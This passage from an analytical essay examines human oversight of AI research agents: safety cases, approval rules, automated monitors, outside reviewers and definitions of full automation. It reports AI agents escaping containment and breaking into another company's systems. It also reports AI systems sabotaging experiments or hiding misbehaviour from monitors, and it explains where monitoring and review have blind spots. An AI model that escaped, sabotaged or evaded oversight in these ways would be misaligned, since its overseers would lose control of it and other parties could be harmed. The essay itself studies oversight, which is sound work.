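- Monitoring during the run misses at most 7% of the errors that remain.

Multiplying these gives 0.07%. By the 3/n rule, the parts need about 30, 30 and 43 clean cases, or 103 in all. The first 30 would have to be real plans, but the company could plant the errors for the other 73.

The weak point is multiplying the failure rates, which assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If 5% of serious errors get past both the rehearsal and the monitoring for the same reason, the overall chance is about 0.5%, seven times too high. Planted errors would reveal this shared blind spot only if somebody thought to plant that kind of error. A person reviewing the safety case would therefore spend much of their time looking for ways several safeguards could fail together.

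In September, OpenAI described its plans for safety cases in training. In wording quoted by thezvi, it called them an "aspirational north star", which is softer than requiring one for a run to continue, and said that AI's unpredictability makes them hard to do as rigorously as in aviation. The guidelines include written dissents, the ability to pause or roll back a run, and approval by senior leaders. thezvi lists those leaders as the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and would like the board and technical staff to have vetoes too. By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced.

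thezvi doubts that following the whole list would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One worry is the method of listing risks one by one, since an argument can deal with every item on a list and still omit the thing that goes wrong.

### Should a person approve every action?

In 2026 OpenAI's agents more than once escaped environments meant to contain them, and on one occasion broke into another company's systems. An obvious response is to require a person's approval before an agent does anything.

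Having people review every decision would be extremely expensive at the scale of the large AI companies. Spending ten seconds on each of the billion or more decisions that Anthropic's agents made in August would take about 2.8 million hours, which is a month's work for more than 17,000 people. If those people objected to one decision in 47,000, the share that Anthropic's automated monitor blocked, each would object about once every 130 hours of review, and people do poorly at finding targets that are much more common than that.

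Anthropic relies on the monitor instead, which usually screens an action within seconds, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. Each week, a person sees only the 50 or so flagged transcripts ranked highest in priority, about one in 2,000 of those flagged. Human review therefore depends heavily on the ranking, and reading a random sample of the rest would show what it misses.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses customer data to argue against compulsory approval. New users of Claude Code let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that people learn to watch and step in, and that a rule requiring approval of every action would add friction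 without necessarily making anyone safer.

Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion. It acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it. Loose supervision may work less well where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. The data don't show whether the interruptions came in time or prevented harm.

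The best argument for requiring approval in advance is that a later review may come too late to prevent harm. During an escape in September, OpenAI's monitors raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. That is quick for a person but far too slow to stop an agent that can delete a dataset or send a file in a second. Approval also leaves a record of who agreed to what.

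The rules OpenAI published in August partly address cases where people can't decide quickly. The highest-priority alerts page its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Because pausing is the default, a slow or confused reviewer delays some research. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (model-running) it covers.

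A narrower rule would require approval only for actions that nobody can undo. In a sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, Anthropic found that only 0.8%, such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible. If the same share applied to its own billion decisions a month, people would have to approve about 8 million of them. At ten seconds each, which is short for an irreversible decision, this would take about 140 people.

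The 0.8% figure also comes from Claude judging actions one at a time. Anthropic couldn't reconstruct how those actions fitted together, and a series of reversible steps can have a permanent result. Each edit to a training set, for example, is easy to undo until somebody releases a model trained on it. It therefore makes more sense to require human approval at points like the start of a large run or a public release than for every command.

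### Measuring the oversight gap

The amount of human review that AI research needs changes as agents improve. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight this research needs and the oversight it gets. The paper uses "oversight" to mean understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. An executive who approves a run without understanding the evidence has control but not oversight in this sense.

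Automation could narrow or widen the gap. More reliable agents need less checking, and AI tools can help people read the detailed logs that agents leave. But agents also produce more work, and if an agent's error rate halves while its output quadruples, there are twice as many errors to find. People who stop writing code may also lose the knowledge they need to judge it, and faster progress raises the stakes of each decision.

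A company can have the staff and tools for review and still skip it to save time, so Chan and colleagues distinguish the capacity for oversight from the oversight people carry out. They propose 14 measures, four of which directly concern high-stakes review.

| Measure | What a company would record | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether staff adopted an AI's recommendation largely unchanged, and how they oversaw it | Staff may understate the AI's role |
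| Defects by level of review | How many AI outputs had defects, who reviewed them and when the defects came to light | People disagree about what counts as a defect |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour | The systems may avoid detection |
| Permission lists | Which actions AI may take, and with what approval | Every team has to keep its list up to date |

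The record of defects would be the most useful for the break-even calculation, because it could show whether human review removes errors. Chan and colleagues estimate that it also takes companies the most effort. Simply comparing reviewed and unreviewed work could mislead, though. If a company sends its riskiest outputs for review, the reviewed work may have more defects even when reviewers are doing well. Assigning some low-stakes outputs to review at random would solve this.

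Frontier runs will never provide enough cases for such a comparison, so the survey of high-stakes decisions is more practical for them. A company could add a few questions to the existing sign-off about what the AI proposed, what people changed and who checked the evidence. If staff adopted the last ten recommendations unchanged, somebody should find out whether the recommendations needed no changes or staff hadn't read them.

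### Outside reviewers and the law

A company that reviews its own decisions has a stake in the outcome, and outsiders have begun to check companies' arguments. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic claimed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed but found the report's evidence inadequate.

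Most of Anthropic's tests for autonomous research had become too easy for its models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 could have chosen it even if each of them thought the chance was 40%.

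Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously while people still chose its direction, so ruling out full automation wasn't enough.

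METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use with no credible account of the model automating a dangerous field. The review was also limited because Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though Anthropic didn't ask for any redactions.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, and Transluce will examine the tests OpenAI uses to measure alignment. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and Goodfire will analyse the models' internal workings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says their access falls well short of the employee-level access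 Sam Altman had pledged. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, so they could all miss a skipped review.

These arrangements are voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses risk under California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act. The assessments cover its externally deployed models, but cover internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. On that reading, the legal duties mostly apply after the research decisions in this section's table have been made, with the exception of public release.

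OpenAI has also backed two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. OpenAI says they would support independent checks on developers, which is different from requiring a person to approve each frontier run.

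## Do people who only check AI research count as research labour?

A company might let AI agents choose experiments, run them and act on the results, and keep people only to approve some of the work. That company has fully automated its research only if approval doesn't count as research. AI companies and forecasters disagree about whether it does, often without noticing, because they build an answer into their definitions of automation.

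### Checking as part of production

Catalini and colleagues' theory implies that checkers do productive work, though they don't discuss job titles at AI companies. In their model, the value people get from agents can't exceed what people can verify. They therefore advise companies to treat verification as "a primary production technology" instead of a compliance function. They recommend a "sandwich", in which people state the aim, machines do the work, and people verify the result and take responsibility for it. They half-jokingly describe their own paper this way, crediting four chatbots with "scalable execution" and themselves with intent and verification, but only the three people are listed as authors.

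Ordinary descriptions of research also include checking. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists interpreting unexpected results among the tasks of research scientists and finding bugs among those of research engineers. On Epoch AI's scale, a task stays at level 4 as long as a person approves the outputs.

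Checking research well can also take as much expertise as doing it. The experts who rejected the agents' papers in the shadow evaluations had spent months working on the same questions.

It is hard to decide which checkers count as research labour. If everyone who can reject the work counts, so does a board member who approves the budget once a year. No company could then fully automate its research while anyone remained accountable for it.

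### Approval as governance

On the opposite view, the person who approves the work is a customer. A buyer who refuses to pay for a house until the builder fixes the roof has improved the house but hasn't built any of it. In the same way, managers could accept or refuse a new model without doing any of the research behind it.

Anthropic's June essay takes roughly this view of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Even with "full" recursive self-improvement, Anthropic expects people to put most of their effort into "oversight, validation, and verification". In its September proposal for tracking AI development, Anthropic also measures AI's share of R&D separately from how well people and monitors oversee the agents. OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher "that can work under human supervision", so it expects a supervisor from the start.

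Taken literally, this view overstates how much the agents can do without people. A company could have 300 experts read everything its agents produce and reject a third of it. The agents would be working under human supervision, as OpenAI's wording requires, but the research might collapse if the experts left.

OpenAI's figures seem to count people who only check AI research as labour. OpenAI says that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. In the same post, it uses "researcher" for any member of that organisation, including people who manage projects or support the work in other ways. A full-time reviewer there would presumably count as human labour in that ratio, even though OpenAI treats the same person as a supervisor in its goal.

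### Whether people slow the work down

For some purposes, whether reviewers slow progress matters more than whether they count as research labour. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, considers what would happen if AI could do only 99% of what scientific progress requires. AI systems might propose and run experiments but be unable to get regulatory clearance for them, or people might not trust the systems with certain tasks. The remaining 1% could then limit progress. He concludes that the explosive growth he has written about would be possible only if the tasks left to people were "quite a small and limited set".

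In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Ryan Greenblatt proposes levels of AI capability based on how much AI speeds up this labour. A "3x AI" helps an AI company make more powerful AI as much as having its employees run three times faster would. The next levels are 10x AI and then AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, at which point "Human help is no longer relevant". In defining these levels, Greenblatt doesn't specify whether anyone checks the work. He later wished he had included full automation of AI R&D as a separate level, probably below the one at which AI beats top experts.

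Speeding up research labour doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because research also needs computing power. Greenblatt guesses that 3x labour would make overall AI progress about 1.6 times faster, and 10x labour about 3.2 times faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* includes a guess that doubling overall progress would take about 5x labour. On its reading, the AI Futures Project's model implies about 8x. It also disputes an Anthropic estimate that seems to imply about 40x. People could therefore agree on how much a review delays research work and still disagree on how much it delays AI progress.

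Measuring delay also doesn't show whether a reviewer contributes anything. A reviewer who approves everything unread after a day slows the work without improving it. Reading finished work in the background and catching a serious error once a month may add a lot and cause no delay. Karnofsky's argument is about delay, but labour normally means contributing, so a reviewer who matters to his argument may not count as labour in the usual sense, and vice versa.

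### What the published definitions imply

Some definitions describe what AI could do, regardless of how a company uses it. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, a company has a "superhuman coder" if it could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. A company with 100 engineers could run 3,000 such agents and still have people review every line the agents wrote. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has a similar milestone, the Automated Coder, which it describes as full automation of coding.

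Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by Ajeya Cotra, uses a thought experiment instead. AI R&D is fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. The newsletter calls the 25% threshold arbitrary and names three other milestones:

- Adequacy is the point at which AI systems could make any progress at all without people.
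- Parity is when removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing the people.
- Supremacy is when removing the people would speed progress up.

The table shows what each definition implies for someone who only checks.

| Source and milestone | Wording or condition | A person who only checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, level 5 | "little or no human involvement" | Allowed if the checking is light |
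| Anthropic, level 5 | AI finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution without human involvement | Not allowed if the AI needs approval to deploy |
| Anthropic, full recursive self-improvement | AI "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" | Allowed |
| OpenAI, automated AI researcher | Works "under human supervision" | Allowed, even if the checking is heavy |
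| AI Futures Project, Automated Coder | "full automation of coding" | Allowed if they check research results; unclear if they check code |
| Toner and colleagues, full automation | "the entire AI R&D process is being driven by AI systems" | Probably allowed, unless their rejections steer the research |
| Planned Obsolescence, full automation | Firing all technical staff slows progress by less than 25% | Allowed if progress would be almost as fast without them |

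If agents designed and built the next Claude and a person then approved its release, this could meet Anthropic's definition of full recursive self-improvement but not its definition of level 5. OpenAI's wording allows much more checking, but it requires more in another way. Fortune (2026) describes the planned researcher as a system that could set its own research questions, which coding milestones don't require.

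Toner and colleagues also treat review as a matter of degree. They suggest tracking signs of automation inside companies, including how often people review or intervene in a task and the fraction of improvements for which an AI would deserve first authorship. An AI could deserve first authorship of nearly every improvement while people still reviewed all of them.

### Six reviewers and 10,000 outputs

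A hypothetical laboratory replaces its 100 researchers with AI agents and six human reviewers. The agents choose the questions, write the code and build each new model. They produce 10,000 outputs a week and act on each one immediately. Each week, the reviewers read a random sample of 200 outputs (2%) and reject four. The laboratory then undoes any work based on the rejected outputs.

Each reviewer reads about 33 outputs a week and can spend a little over an hour on each. At that pace, reading everything would take 300 reviewers, three times the original research staff.

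Four questions help to show whether the reviewers are doing research labour:

| Question | What to look for | The six reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If the reviewer were removed, would results get worse? | Errors that no other check would have caught | Slightly |
| Does the reviewer ever change an outcome? | Rejections that nobody overrules | Yes, four times a week |
| Does work wait for the reviewer? | The time between finishing an output and using it | No |
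| Is the review there to find errors or to assign responsibility? | Whether anyone with the right job title could do it equally well | To find errors |

The first answer is "slightly" because the reviewers read only 200 of the 10,000 outputs. If they miss 30% of errors and never reject correct work, their four rejections imply about 5.7 errors in the outputs they read and about 286 in all 10,000, so they stop only 1.4% of the errors. With the report's usual costs, the four rejections save $40,000 a week and the 200 reviews cost $40,000, so the laboratory breaks even.

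That result depends on which outputs the reviewers read. If they read changes about to go into large training runs, where an error costs $100,000, four rejections would save $400,000 for the same $40,000. A rejection is also worth more if it leads someone to a bug in the evaluation harness that has affected other results. But if an AI reviewer costing 30 cents would have caught the same four errors, the six people add almost nothing. It therefore makes sense to compare the reviewers with the best available replacement as well as with no review.

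So the six reviewers in the original case do some research labour, but not much. The laboratory would count as fully automated under most published definitions. Anthropic's level 5 is the hardest to apply because the agents deploy their work without waiting for anyone, but a person later examines 2% of it and can reverse it.

### Changing one fact at a time

The table shows how the classification changes if the reviewers never reject anything, if all the agents' work must wait a day for approval, or if the law requires a person's signature before the laboratory can use a result. In the signature case, the reviewers still read only 2% of the work and sign the rest at once.

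| Fully automated? | Original case | Never reject | Wait a day | Signature required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, level 5 | Probably | Probably | No, level 4 | Unclear |
| Anthropic, level 5 | Yes for the unread 98% | Yes for the unread 98% | No | No |
| Anthropic, full recursive self-improvement | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, automated AI researcher | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Futures Project, Automated Coder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
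| Toner and colleagues | Probably | Probably | Doubtful | Probably |
| Planned Obsolescence | Yes | Yes | Only if the wait ends when the staff go | No, while the law applies |

If the reviewers never reject anything, their work keeps the same classification, but the case for calling it research labour is weaker. They may still be useful, as a smoke alarm is even if it has never gone off. If they would catch any error they saw, 200 clean reviews in a week also show that probably no more than 1.5% of the outputs are wrong. Reviews by people who would miss nearly every error contribute almost nothing.

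The day's wait changes much more. Suppose each experiment takes six hours and the next one depends on its result. Without the wait, the agents could run four a day. With it, they finish one every 30 hours, so a line of research moves a fifth as fast. Agents that would otherwise have been 10x AIs would be roughly 2x, below the lowest of Greenblatt's levels. Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement no longer fits, because its pace depends entirely on computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms. Toner and colleagues describe a similar possibility, in which tasks that AI can't do hold back overall progress and companies never reach full automation.

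A small change to the rule would avoid most of this delay. If only the 2% that reviewers read had to wait, the average delay would be about half an hour per experiment, and research would run only about 7% slower.

The result of the firing test depends on whether the laboratory keeps its approval rule after firing its reviewers. If it dropped the rule, its research would run five times faster, so it would easily pass the test and even reach "supremacy", although the reviewers had been slowing it severely. If it kept the rule, nobody could approve anything and progress would stop. Anyone using the test needs to say which case they mean.

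Similarly, if all six reviewers resigned, the laboratory couldn't legally use its results, but that wouldn't show that signing had contributed to the research. A person who signs work unread is there to take responsibility, and any other authorised person could do it equally well. Signing unread work therefore isn't research labour by the fourth question in the earlier table. Catalini and colleagues would probably still call it productive, because they expect underwriting (accepting liability for what machines produce) to become an important human job.

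### Why the label matters

The same laboratory can look more or less automated depending on what we count. It has cut its research staff by 94%. People never read 98% of its outputs, and they leave 99.96% of them unchanged. Only the last of these measures meets a 99% threshold for automation, the kind used in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The model also doesn't separate research taste from software engineering, so it can't give separate dates for agents that do all the engineering and agents that also judge the results.

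Changing the definition of powerful AI can double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects it within a few years, according to Planned Obsolescence. Planned Obsolescence predicts that AI research will reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later, and supremacy within another year. Two people with the same expectations about the technology could therefore give dates about three years apart if one is forecasting adequacy and the other supremacy.

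Human delays can also affect when coding is fully automated. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model predicts full automation about three to five years later than its previous model did. An important reason is that it predicts AI will speed up research less before then. If work has to wait for reviewers, that speed-up will be smaller still.

A company's policy can also stop it from ever reaching a milestone. If Anthropic always required a person to approve deployment, none of that work could reach level 5, even if the reviewers had nothing left to correct. The level 5 figure would then reflect this policy, but readers could mistake it for a limit on what AI can do.

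Counting any human review as research labour may be the more dangerous mistake. If a safety rule did this and applied only to "fully automated" AI research, a laboratory could avoid the rule by keeping six reviewers, at a cost of about $2 million a year, while its agents worked as fast as before and nobody read 98% of the results. METR (2026) objected to Anthropic's February Risk Report on similar grounds. A rule based on the speed of progress and the share of work that people understand would be much harder to avoid this way.
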